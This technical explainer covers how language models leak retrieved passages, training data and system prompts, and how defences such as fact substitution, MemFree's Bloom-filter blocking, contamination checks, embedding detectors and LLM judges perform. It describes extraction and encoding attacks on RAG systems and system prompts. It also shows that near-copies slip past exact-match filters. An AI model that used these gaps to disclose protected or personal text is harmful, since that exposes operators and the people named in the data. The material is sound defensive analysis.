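KFS-RAG, the defence Zhang and colleagues tested, replaces the retrieved passages with a few short facts before the answering model sees them. A small model first drafts an answer. The software shortlists words in the passages that seem to have influenced the draft, deletes each in turn, and picks as the keyword the one whose removal makes the draft hardest to reproduce. A second model then extracts short facts about that keyword. For example, if a user asks who made the devices that adjust the James Webb telescope's mirror, the answering model receives a sentence naming Ball Aerospace and almost nothing else from the passage.

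The table compares this with three alternatives. All columns except the last give ROUGE-L scores, and the two leakage columns come from attacks on the system that answered simple questions.

| What the model received | Quality, simple questions | Quality, multi-step questions | Leakage, shared wording | Leakage, embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 0.141 | 0.593 | 0.913 | 0.916 |
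| Paraphrased passages | 0.139 | 0.498 | 0.397 | 0.713 |
| Facts about a random keyword | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.238 | 0.693 |
| Facts about the chosen keyword | 0.140 | 0.474 | 0.238 | 0.714 |

Fact substitution reduced shared wording by about three quarters but reduced embedding similarity by less than a quarter. Much of this difference may come from the embedding measure itself, which stayed at 0.42 even when the system returned only keywords. With fact substitution, the share of whole passages that an attacker could recover fell from 70.8% to 21.0%.

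Answers to simple questions were as good as before, but answers to multi-step questions scored a fifth lower, probably because one keyword rarely covers every step. A query took 6.7 seconds instead of 6.0. Choosing the right keyword keeps the answers useful, but facts about a random keyword leaked about as little, so the protection seems to come from giving the model less text.

Instructing the model to refuse such attacks worked better than fact substitution on the multi-step questions. Shared wording under attack was 0.125, compared with 0.285, and quality was almost the same, at 0.465. A similar instruction hardly helped in the 2024 medical experiment, so the effect evidently depends on the model, the wording and the attack.

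Sensitive facts can also remain when overlap is low. *RAG-CT* (2026) counts leaked names, phone numbers and other personal details instead of shared words, and by that measure rephrasing or summarizing the retrieved text reduced leakage only marginally. Fact substitution removes what the question doesn't need, which protects the rest of the document from someone trying to extract it. But it does this regardless of who is asking. If the sales assistant asks whether the Leeds shop will be open in April, the method is designed to keep the closing date because the question needs it.

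## Can training data leak past a filter that blocks exact copies?

Training data can leak past a filter that blocks exact copies. In a 2022 experiment, a filter stopped a model from completing any stored run of ten tokens. Exact copies of training passages fell from more than 12,000 to 4, but the model still wrote near-copies that differed by a few characters. Two years later, other researchers applied the same filter to story writing. It removed almost all the near-exact copying but left copied plots and characters as common as before.

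### Why a training set needs a compact index

Training raises the probability a language model assigns to each next token of the training text. The model retains only general patterns from most texts, but it assigns such high probabilities to the wording of some passages, especially ones that occur many times, that it can continue them from the first few words. Researchers call this memorization. A memorized passage may be a software licence or a famous speech, but it may also contain someone's phone number.

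An operator can compare each reply directly with a two-page system prompt. The Pile, a public collection of text that researchers often use to study memorization, is about 800 gigabytes, and a filter that acts while the model is writing has to search it again for every token. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a filter called MemFree that does this with a small index. It works as follows:

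- The model proposes its next token.
- The software joins the proposed token to the nine before it and looks up this 10-gram in the index.
- If the index contains the 10-gram, the software sets the token's probability to zero, and the model picks another token.

The filter needs only one lookup per proposed token because it has already checked all the earlier token sequences. A simpler filter would wait for the complete output and run the model again if it found a copy, but a model that assigns a very high probability to a memorized passage may produce it again. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues indexed only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, because models mostly memorize repeated text.

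### Looking up a run in a Bloom filter

The index is a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each turn an n-gram into a position in the row. To store an n-gram, the software sets the bits at its positions to 1 without keeping the n-gram itself. To look one up, it calculates the positions again and checks whether all those bits are 1.

Suppose the row has only 12 bits, numbered 0 to 11, and the software uses two hash functions. It stores two five-word runs from the shop's refund instruction. In this made-up example, the hash functions map "never offer refunds above 40" to positions 2 and 7, and "approval from the duty manager" to positions 7 and 10, so bits 2, 7 and 10 are now 1. The table shows three lookups.

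| Run | Positions | Bits there | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never offer refunds above 40" | 2 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Stored | Yes |
| "the shop opens at nine" | 4 and 10 | 0 and 1 | Not stored | Yes |
| "please wait near the entrance" | 2 and 10 | 1 and 1 | Stored | No |

The only error a Bloom filter can make is a false match, as in the last row. The software never changes a 1 back to 0, so it always recognizes a run it has stored. But it also matches a run it never stored if other runs have set all of that run's bits. With three of the 12 bits set, a new run has a (3/12)², or about 6%, chance of a false match.

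For N n-grams and a chosen false positive rate f, the filter needs this many bits:

m = −N × ln(f) ÷ (ln 2)²

The best number of hash functions is (m ÷ N) × ln 2. A false positive rate of 1% requires about 9.6 bits per n-gram and seven hash functions, however long the n-grams are. Ippolito and colleagues' filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion n-grams at that false positive rate. Storing every 10-gram in the Pile would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. One processor core did 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds, so speed was not a problem.

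Even a 1% false positive rate adds up over a long text. A text with 200 runs has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of at least one false match. When Ippolito and colleagues checked reference summaries of scientific papers, about 87% contained a run that the filter would block, although only 1.4% of all runs matched. A false match usually means replacing one token, which a reader may not notice. It does more harm when the blocked words have no substitute, as in the official name of a law.

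### What the filter let through

Ippolito and colleagues tested the filter on GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and had them generate the next 50. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages exactly without the filter and 4 with it. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so the filter's index didn't contain them.

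The filter was less effective against near-copies than exact ones. The models often replaced a blocked token and then returned to the memorized passage. They misspelled words, altered punctuation or spacing, and wrote "&" for "and", without being asked to disguise the text. Changing one token in ten is enough to avoid every stored 10-gram, so up to nine tenths of the wording can survive. Many of the closest copies were lists of numbers.

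Ippolito and colleagues counted a continuation as a near-copy if its BLEU score against the original was above 0.75. By this standard, models without any filter had memorized up to twice as many passages as an exact-match test found. The MemFree filter blocked nearly every exact copy and also lowered the similarity, most of all for passages that occur very often in the Pile. It worked about equally well on small and large models. But it still left scores of around 0.6, which means the continuations shared a lot of wording with the originals.

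GitHub's Copilot, a commercial product that suggests program code, had the same weakness. Its optional filter hid suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, but Copilot still suggested a well-known function almost unchanged when the surrounding code followed a different style. On ordinary input, suggestions sometimes passed the filter because Copilot had changed capitals or made small errors. GPT-3, a 2020 model, also continued in the changed style when a prompt altered the style of a text. One version closely reproduced the rest of 30 out of 42 open-source licences when given the original opening, and 25 when the opening had unusual formatting.

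Ippolito and colleagues argue that definitions of memorization that count only exact copies are too narrow. Under such a definition, the MemFree filter is almost perfect, yet a person would recognize many of its outputs as copies. They acknowledge that they don't have a good replacement. Their BLEU threshold can count too much or too little as memorization, code and prose need different standards, and nobody can list every possible change of style in advance. They would keep exact matching as a test for undeniable copies because it takes little compute, which seems right. Blocking exact copies can also reveal to an attacker that a passage was in the training data.

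### Near-copies in later models

Most tests of memorization check only the most likely continuation of a passage. A user normally gets a random choice among likely continuations, so the total probability of all continuations that count as copies is a better measure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability for continuations within five token edits of the original 50 tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14% chance of writing the exact text and at least a 72% chance of writing the exact text or a near-copy.

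Cooper and colleagues estimated the total probability of a near-copy by keeping the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and adding up the probabilities of the near-copies they found at the end. This method can miss some near-copies but never counts too many, so their figures are minimums. An exact calculation is not feasible because more than a trillion continuations differ from the original by two tokens or fewer, and estimating a small probability by random sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

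Researchers could extract 1.42% of a sample of Wikipedia passages exactly from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 2.57% when they counted near-copies. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, counting near-copies added 1,606 passages. For 80% of these passages, the model had no chance of producing an exact copy under the sampling method the researchers used. Counting near-copies added only 76 passages for the smallest Llama 2 model, so exact matching missed far more in the larger one.

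These near-copies typically differ from the original in spelling, punctuation and spacing, so they are not paraphrases, and a filter could undo many of the changes by normalizing the text. A filter that blocks any ten-token match would also catch most of them if it had indexed the passage. Four edits to a 50-token continuation leave at least 46 original tokens in at most five unbroken pieces, so at least one piece has ten or more tokens. The results show how much a search for complete exact passages misses, but they are weaker evidence about filters that check short runs.

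*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers recovered nearly complete books from some open models and, despite safeguards, long near-verbatim passages from commercial models.

A match alone doesn't prove that a model memorized the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that models can also produce predictable text they never saw, and recommends using similar text from outside the training data to set the threshold. Cooper and colleagues ran such a check on Wikipedia articles newer than OLMo 2, and the extraction rate stayed near zero.

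### Copied plots, characters and facts

A model can also retell a novel in new sentences. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured this by giving models the beginning of a story based on an event in a copyrighted novel and asking for an original continuation. A small language model checked the new story against a list of about 20 events from the novel, taken from a published study guide. A text search looked for names of the novel's characters that the request had not mentioned. A story counted as copying if it passed a threshold of five events or three characters.

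They also tested for near-exact copying, using a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.8, and asked questions about facts in the books. The table shows the results with and without MemFree. Fact recall is an F1 score from 0 to 100, and the other figures are the share of outputs that counted as copying.

| Model | Near-exact text | Events | Characters | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% | 30.1 |
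| Llama 2 70B with MemFree | 0.3% | 3.8% | 10.9% | 30.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |

The filter removed 94% of the near-exact copying by Llama 3 70B but had practically no effect on its copying of events or characters. Human readers found that about a third of the events the event checker reported were not in the stories. The checker made these errors both with and without the filter, so they can't explain why the filter had so little effect.

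Literal copying can fall without a drop in plot copying. Near-exact copying fell from 2.0% in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.4% in GPT-4 Turbo, while event copying rose from 1.5% to 3.4%. *ParaPO* (2025) trained a model to avoid reproducing its training text, which reduced literal copying but had little effect on the copying of events and characters.

Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, compared three more recent defences. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five old novels until it had memorised much of the text. Then they asked it to continue passages, describe scenes and answer short factual questions. A good defence would block the first two kinds of request and still let the model answer the questions.

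None of the three defences did this well. One steered the model away from words to which a smaller model, also given extra training on the novels, gave high probability. It reduced verbatim copying by only about a quarter. Training the model to prefer refusals removed almost all the verbatim copying, but 58% of its factual answers then contained loops of repeated text. A classifier that examined the model's internal activity before each answer left only one of 200 scene descriptions too similar to the novel, but it did so by refusing 84% of the requests. Alshehyari and colleagues conclude that suppressing only the non-literal copying is still an open problem.

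Their measure of non-literal copying is also rough. They set the similarity threshold by comparing passages from unrelated books, so an original description of a scene in *Dracula* might exceed the threshold simply because it is about that scene. They call the threshold a screening rule, not a legal test. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that copying benchmarks in general are not legal tests, because liability also depends on matters such as fair use.

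Copyright research is an incomplete guide to confidential data, because copyright generally doesn't protect facts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat fact recall as a benefit that a defence should preserve. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which reduced character copying in a small test, treats overlapping events in news articles as mostly unimportant for the same reason. But for a company that trained a model on personnel files, the fact-recall scores would measure the leak. MemFree provided no protection by that measure, because the scores were the same with and without it.

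### Copies in the training data that are almost the same

Developers also try to prevent memorization by deleting repeated passages before training. They usually delete exact repeats, often of 50 tokens or more. MemFree's index also relies on exact repeats, because it contains only 10-grams that occur at least ten times.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested whether slightly altered copies of a passage also add to a model's memorization of it. They put artificial 100-token passages, along with altered copies, into the training data of four small models. They then measured how well they could distinguish passages a model was trained on from passages it wasn't, and expressed the effect of each altered copy as a fraction of that of an exact copy.

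A copy with ten of its 100 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy, depending on the model, and a copy with half its tokens replaced still had 0.13 to 0.19 times the effect. So 20 copies that each differ in a tenth of their tokens could have about the effect of 12 exact copies. If the differences are random, a given 10-gram survives unchanged in about 35% of the copies (0.9¹⁰), or seven of the 20, so MemFree would leave most of that passage out of its index.

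Such near-duplicates are common. *Mosaic Memory* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that almost 30% of the repeated passages in the Pile also had a near-duplicate with at most four tokens changed. The 2026 study examined passages that occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a dataset from which developers had already removed near-identical documents. On average, each passage also had roughly 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that share a template and differ mainly in the name and a few details.

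Paraphrases had much less effect than small edits. Shilov and colleagues had three language models reword the passages, and each reworded copy contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. The paraphrases that kept the most wording had the most effect. Memorization in the tested models therefore seems to depend mainly on shared words and only slightly on shared meaning. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) blurs the distinction between small edits and paraphrases by stating that modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. The tested models had at most a few billion parameters and were already trained before the study, so larger models trained from scratch might memorize more meaning.

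### Test questions that entered training in other words

Rewording also causes problems when text enters a model through training. If the training data contains the questions of a public test, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Contamination detection checks for this exposure during training, which differs from disclosure in an output because a model may be trained on a text without ever repeating any of it.

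Developers commonly search the training data for long n-grams from the test and remove the matches. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3. This kind of search misses a reworded question for the same reason that the five-word filter misses a paraphrased system prompt. It also raises false alarms on multiple-choice tests, because different questions can have the same set of answer options.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained models on reworded test questions. The models reached the level of GPT-4, then a leading model, on MMLU (57 academic subjects), HumanEval (programming) and GSM-8k (school mathematics). In a post for Arena, they report that a model with only 13 billion parameters scored 85.9 on MMLU. Neither n-gram overlap nor embedding similarity reliably identified the reworded questions. On American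 history, for instance, embeddings could hardly distinguish a reworded question from other questions on the subject.

This result is compatible with the finding that paraphrases contribute little to memorization, because the two experiments measured different things. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a model recognized the original wording, while Yang and colleagues tested whether it gave the right answer, which on MMLU is a single letter. A model can learn an answer from a reworded question without being able to recite the original. Similarly, it can learn a confidential fact from a paraphrase of a memo even if every copy of the memo's wording has been deleted from the training data.

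Contamination is still a practical problem. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions exactly or almost exactly.

### Comparing a text with its own variants

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data. *SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how well a model predicts a program with how well it predicts ten variants of it. A language model writes the variants, which do the same thing as the original but use different function and variable names. *SrDetection* also replaces the example inputs and outputs in the task. If the tested model saw the original in training, it should predict the original better than any of the variants.

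When the tester can see the model's probabilities, the method compares perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average natural logarithm of the probability of each token)

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In one example, the original program had a perplexity of 1.71 and the variants ranged from 2.03 to 2.76, so the method flagged the program. When the tester can see only the model's outputs, the tester gives the model the first part of each version and has it write the rest. The method flags the program if the model's continuation of the original shares more 7-grams with the true ending than its continuations of the variants do with theirs.

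Li and colleagues tested this by training two models on half of a set of programming problems, mixed with ordinary web text. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for seen and unseen problems. Random guessing would score about 50.

| What the tester sees | Model | 1 pass over the data | 3 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| Probabilities | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0 | 81.9 | 84.1 |
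| Outputs only | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 66.0 | 81.9 |
| Outputs only | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 | 62.8 | 78.5 |

The method did better than all six alternatives in the comparison when it had access to the model's probabilities. It was hardly better than guessing when it had only the outputs of a model that had made one training pass over the problem, so the outputs-only version needs a model that has been trained on the problem several times.

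The experiment probably understates false alarms. Before training, Li and colleagues removed every problem whose original was already easier for the model than its variants, because some of these might have been in the model's earlier training data. But an original may also be easier because a person's choice of names is more natural than ten forced alternatives. The method would flag all such problems, so removing them meant it started with no false alarms on the rest.

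Li and colleagues did not remove such problems when they applied the method to 15 published models. With access to probabilities, it flagged 92.9% of BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, for Qwen2.5-7B. They interpret such high rates as possible leakage that searches for overlapping text miss. But the version that uses only outputs also flagged 50% of BigCodeBench for Code Llama, which was released in 2023, the year before BigCodeBench. Code Llama may have been trained on similar code, but it can't have been trained on the finished benchmark, so many of these flags are probably false alarms.

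The method can also miss reworded copies. It treats the variants as unseen and tests whether the model does better on the original wording. A model trained only on a reworded copy, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, might do no better on the original. It could then answer correctly while the method detected no exposure.

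## Do detectors that compare meaning catch what overlap misses?

Detectors that compare meaning catch far more reworded text than overlap-based detectors do, but many of their alarms are false. In a 2025 test on scientific articles that language models had paraphrased, the best meaning-based detector found 82% of the copied text, while a detector based on shared n-grams found 8%. About two fifths of the text that the meaning-based detector marked had not been copied. Such detectors are likely to raise similar false alarms on chatbot replies, because a harmless reply is often about the same subject as the system prompt.

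### From words to vectors

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. Detectors usually measure the closeness of two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The calculation is the same for real vectors, which have hundreds of numbers.

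Plagiarism detectors that use embeddings mostly follow these steps:

1. If the source is unknown, search a collection for documents that resemble the suspicious one.
2. Split both documents into sentences or paragraphs and turn each piece into a vector.
3. For each piece of the suspicious document, find the closest pieces of the source and keep the pairs that score above a threshold.
4. Check doubtful pairs with a slower but more accurate model.
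5. Merge neighbouring matches into passages and discard passages that are too short.

An operator with one system prompt can skip the search. *Hierarchical Generative Plagiarism Detection Method* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version of the other steps. The method compares sentences using two embedding models and weighted word counts, and accepts a pair as soon as one of the three scores is high enough. Otherwise, it uses a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, further trained to compare sentences. The classifier processes both sentences together, so it can relate individual words, whereas an embedding model processes each sentence separately. To save time, the classifier is run on only the five closest candidates from each method of comparison.

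Wahle and colleagues trained a classifier to work without the source. Classifiers like this learn from examples, so they may do badly on unfamiliar kinds of rewording.

Merging rejoins matches that rewording has broken up. Su and colleagues join matched sentences if they come in the same order in both documents and are at most five sentences apart. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, tested a similar method on students' programs, along with one that removes useless lines and puts the rest in a standard order. These defences widened the typical gap in similarity between copied and independent programs by up to 99.65 percentage points when lines had been inserted, but by at most 19 when AI had rewritten the code. This is probably because a thorough rewrite leaves few matches to join.

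### PAN 2025: paragraphs rewritten by language models

PAN, the contest series that produced most of the evidence on disguised copying, returned to plagiarism in 2025 after a ten-year break. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe et al., 2025) describes the new test collection. The organizers paired each scientific article with a very similar one, then replaced some paragraphs in one article with paraphrased paragraphs from the other. They generated the paraphrases with Llama 3.3 70B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral 7B.

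The organizers gave the models three levels of instruction. For 60% of the paragraphs, they asked only for a paraphrase. For 30%, they asked for a thorough reformulation that shared as few words as possible with the original. For 10%, they asked for a complete rephrasing that also fitted the preceding paragraph.

Of the 78,038 document pairs, 54,173 contain copied text. In another 18,939, a model paraphrased some of an article's own paragraphs without taking anything from the other article. These pairs reveal whether a detector flags machine-written text instead of copying. The remaining 4,926 pairs are unaltered.

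Four teams entered, and the organizers added four detectors of their own. The table gives recall and precision, weighted by length, on the new collection and on the PAN collection from 2012.

| Detector | Recall, 2025 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, 2012 | Precision, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared n-grams (2012 baseline) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Linq embeddings | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
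| Qwen2 embeddings | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Llama embeddings | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Su and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Team foshan-university | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Team yukino | 0.50 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Team jrluo | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Linq, a model designed for searching text that the organizers added after the contest, found the most by a wide margin. Most detectors found more of the text from Mistral, the smallest model, than from the other models. Almost all did worst on the most demanding instruction.

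The results depended heavily on the embedding model. The Qwen2 and Llama detectors marked an article's own paraphrased paragraphs more often than copied ones, about twice as often for Llama. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think the two articles in each pair were so similar that even unrelated paragraphs scored high. The operator of a shop's chatbot has the same problem, because most customers ask about things the chatbot's instructions cover.

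Team jrluo first filtered pairs by comparing weighted word counts, then sent only the remaining pairs to a trained classifier. The organizers suspect that this filter was too strict. Even a good classifier could not recover a paraphrase that the filter had already removed.

On the 2012 data, Linq's recall fell to 0.45. Greiner-Petter and colleagues caution that they split the documents into paragraphs, which suits the 2025 data but was wrong for the 2012 data, where copied passages don't follow paragraph boundaries. The drop therefore reflects both how they split the documents and how well the embeddings work on different text.

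The n-gram baseline still beat Linq on the older data, 0.29 to 0.17, by the contest's plagdet score. But plagdet penalizes fragmented detections, and Linq reported each copied passage in about eight pieces. Without that penalty, the F1 scores calculated from the table are 0.55 for Linq and 0.52 for the baseline. Linq found more of the copying, while the baseline made almost no false detections, so the two were about equally good on this data for an operator who needs only one alarm per reply.

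Su and colleagues and team foshan-university both split documents into sentences, so paragraph splitting can't explain why they found almost nothing in the older collection. Both had set their thresholds on the 2025 training data, and those thresholds may not have suited the older texts. Sağlam and Schmid warn against evaluating detectors at a fixed similarity threshold for this reason. An operator will probably need to choose a new threshold for each system prompt, and possibly another after changing the prompt.

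Even the result on the 2025 data is probably optimistic. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) say in *Overview of PAN 2026* that inserting paragraphs into a finished article was unrealistic and that simple embedding comparisons found those paragraphs relatively easily.

### PAN 2026: finding the sources of a new article

In the 2026 contest, described in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026), detectors had to search 100,000 papers for the sources of new articles. Four language models had written the articles, basing each one on two to four of those papers. This task is closer to detecting leaks from an office assistant with a large document collection than from a chatbot with one system prompt.

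The simplest baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that adds up a weight for each word two texts share, with rarer words weighted more heavily. With a basic rarity weight, a word that occurs in ten of 100,000 articles gets a weight of ln(100,000/10), or 9.2, while one that occurs in half of them gets 0.7. BM25 also gives less credit for each repeat of a word and adjusts for document length.

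The contest ranked systems by nDCG@10, which rewards a system for placing the right sources near the top of its first ten results. A source with relevance grade r at position i earns:

(2ʳ − 1) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

Dividing the total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1. In an article with three sources, the source the model incorporated last has grade 2 and the others have grade 1. A system that ranks the grade-2 source first and misses the other two scores 3/4.13, or 0.73, so a high score doesn't mean the system found every source.

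The main test used 200 articles, which the organizers selected with the help of other language models. A second test used 543 articles without that selection.

| Method | Main test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, whole articles | 0.553 | 0.477 |
| Linq embeddings, whole articles | 0.391 | 0.450 |
| Matching numbers only | 0.184 | 0.065 |
| BM25, paragraph by paragraph | 0.626 | 0.699 |
| E5 embeddings | 0.385 | 0.443 |
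| E5 embeddings and BM25 | 0.585 | 0.690 |
| Best entry: BM25 and GTE embeddings, single sentences | 0.799 | – |

Word matching beat embeddings in the main test because technical terms often survive heavy paraphrasing. The article selection probably helped word matching too, since it favoured articles with searchable traces of their sources. Without that selection, BM25 (word matching) had almost no lead over Linq (embeddings).

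Numbers also tend to survive, because models treat them as hard facts. By themselves, though, they were a poor guide to the source.

The winning team, JLP, searched with one sentence at a time, which worked better in its tests than groups of up to ten sentences or whole articles. It combined the rankings from BM25 and an embedding model, and its top ten results contained 85% of the sources on average.

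Sentence-level comparison can reverse the ranking of the methods. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, reran the main test with their own versions of several methods. When they compared sentences with short sections of the sources, Linq scored 0.743, while BM25 with sentence-length queries scored only 0.505. A single vector for a whole article blurs its many subjects, so a copied idea has little influence on the result. An operator should therefore compare each sentence of a reply with each sentence of the system prompt. For a ten-sentence reply and a 40-sentence prompt, that takes only 400 vector comparisons.

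### Does the source make the text easier to predict?

Two texts can be similar because they cover the same subject, even if neither writer has seen the other's work. Guo and colleagues tried to separate copying from similarity by measuring how much a possible source helps a language model predict the suspicious text. For each token, they calculate:

gain = ln(probability with the source in the context) − ln(probability without it)

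Suppose a model gives "40" a probability of 0.02 after the words "Refunds over", and 0.60 when the refund instruction is also in its input. The gain for that token is ln(0.60/0.02), or about 3.4. The detector averages the gains over the whole text, or over the tokens with the largest gains, and flags the text if the average is above a threshold.

The table gives results on 6,791 pairs of whole documents derived from the PAN 2025 collection.

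| Method | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared character n-grams | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Linq embeddings | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B as a judge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Average gain, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.94 |

The n-grams did better than Linq here, although they had found almost nothing in the contest. The contest measured how much copied text a detector marked, whereas Guo and colleagues asked only whether a pair of documents contained copying. In an article with many copied paragraphs, the surviving technical terms can together provide enough evidence of copying. A short leak in a chatbot's reply doesn't contain enough text for that evidence to build up.

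Guo and colleagues also tested 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same events, treating all of them as independent. The average gain still flagged 63% of them. A classifier that used the distribution of gains flagged only two pairs, but Guo and colleagues note a trade-off between avoiding false flags from shared topics and detecting copying. The method also takes more computing than comparing vectors.

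The problem is harder with a chatbot. If its instructions say to refuse large refunds, a model given those instructions can predict a refusal more easily. A high gain could therefore mean that the chatbot is only following its instructions, not leaking them.

### Comparing across languages

One of the two main ways to compare a French reply with an English system prompt is to translate them into a common language. The operator can translate the prompt in advance into every language the chatbot uses, or translate each reply into English before checking it. Advance translation adds no delay, but it covers only the languages the operator thought of. A text also has many correct translations, so a word-matching detector will still be comparing paraphrases.

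The other way is to use a multilingual embedding model, which is trained to place a sentence and its translation close together. This needs no translation step and works with any language the model handles well. But the false alarms remain, because a harmless French reply about refunds will also be close to the English instruction.

The new PAN results provide little evidence about either method, because both contests used English articles. Guo and colleagues also tested mainly English text and list other languages as future work. In the older PAN-based test that Kraus described, a method that began by translating the documents missed most of the copying. Translation software has improved greatly since then, so current systems should do better, but an operator should test every language separately. A detector designed for English, such as the one by Su and colleagues, may fail on French even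 if the underlying method is sound.

### Searching a model's past outputs

Embeddings and BM25 can also compare a text with everything a model has written. In 2023 this was a proposal for recognizing AI-generated text after someone had paraphrased it. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, suggested that the company running a model store every output. Anyone with a suspicious text could then ask whether it resembled a stored one:

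score = the highest cosine similarity between the text and any stored output

The method labels a text AI-generated if its score exceeds a threshold. Using a database of 15 million outputs, it detected 97.3% of paraphrases of book-like text and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-like text, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written texts. Paraphrasing reduced the detection rate of DetectGPT, which relies on statistical properties of the text, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

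BM25, which matches words, worked better than the embedding model Krishna and colleagues tested, although they describe their method as a search by meaning. In one test with 9,000 stored outputs, BM25 found 95.2% of heavily paraphrased texts, and the embedding model found 75.4%. The paraphrases evidently kept enough distinctive words for BM25 to match.

This defence detects whether a model wrote a text, which is always true of a chatbot's reply, so the result doesn't show whether the reply leaks anything. To use the defence to protect a system prompt, the operator has to fill the database with the protected text instead of the model's outputs.

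Stored outputs could still help with an investigation. If a competitor publishes something that looks like the shop's instructions, the shop could search its records for the conversation that disclosed them. But the search would work poorly for a single instruction. With a 20-word query, BM25 detected less than a quarter of the paraphrases, and it needed about 50 words to work well. Storing every conversation also creates another collection of private text to protect.

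### An LLM judge on every reply

An LLM judge can consider context that a similarity score leaves out. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) uses a common setup, giving an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, the system prompt, the user's message and the reply, and asking it to choose between "Leakage" and "No Leakage". Copies, fragments, paraphrases and encoded text all count as leakage, as does any information that could help someone reconstruct the instructions.

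Published accuracy figures vary widely. The Llama 3 8B judge tested by Guo and colleagues flagged nearly every pair, so it had perfect recall but was useless. Wang and colleagues tested a judge on summaries passed between agents, using a threshold they had fixed in advance on other data. It had high recall and a precision above 0.97. But most of the outputs in that test were leaks, so even a judge that flagged everything would have had a precision of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

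*PersistBench* (2026) tests whether assistants bring up remembered information where it doesn't belong. Its judge had a recall of 85% and a precision of 68% on 52 outputs that a person had also labelled, which implies it caught 17 of 20 problems and wrongly flagged 8 of 32 acceptable outputs, a false positive rate of 25%. If one reply in a thousand were a leak, a judge with that rate would raise about 250 false alarms per leak. Even the judge used by Dong and colleagues, which wrongly flagged 17 of 350 harmless replies, would raise about 50 per leak.

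A live judge also delays the answer. Chatbots normally display text as the model writes it, but here the operator must hold the reply back until the judge has checked it. Smaller models are much faster. The detector by Nayan and colleagues, which checks only incoming queries, takes 33 milliseconds on average.

The computation needed grows with traffic. If the judge's instructions, a 600-word system prompt and a short reply come to 1,300 tokens, checking a million replies a day means processing 1.3 billion tokens a day. Reusing the results for the unchanging part of the input would reduce the computation.

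Another way to save compute is to run the judge only on replies flagged by a detector that needs less of it. The combined detector that Dong and colleagues used to count leaks would save little, because it sends every low-overlap reply to the judge, and nearly every reply in ordinary traffic has low overlap. A live system needs a first check that uses little compute and clears most harmless replies. That check must not rely on shared words alone, or it will repeat team jrluo's mistake.

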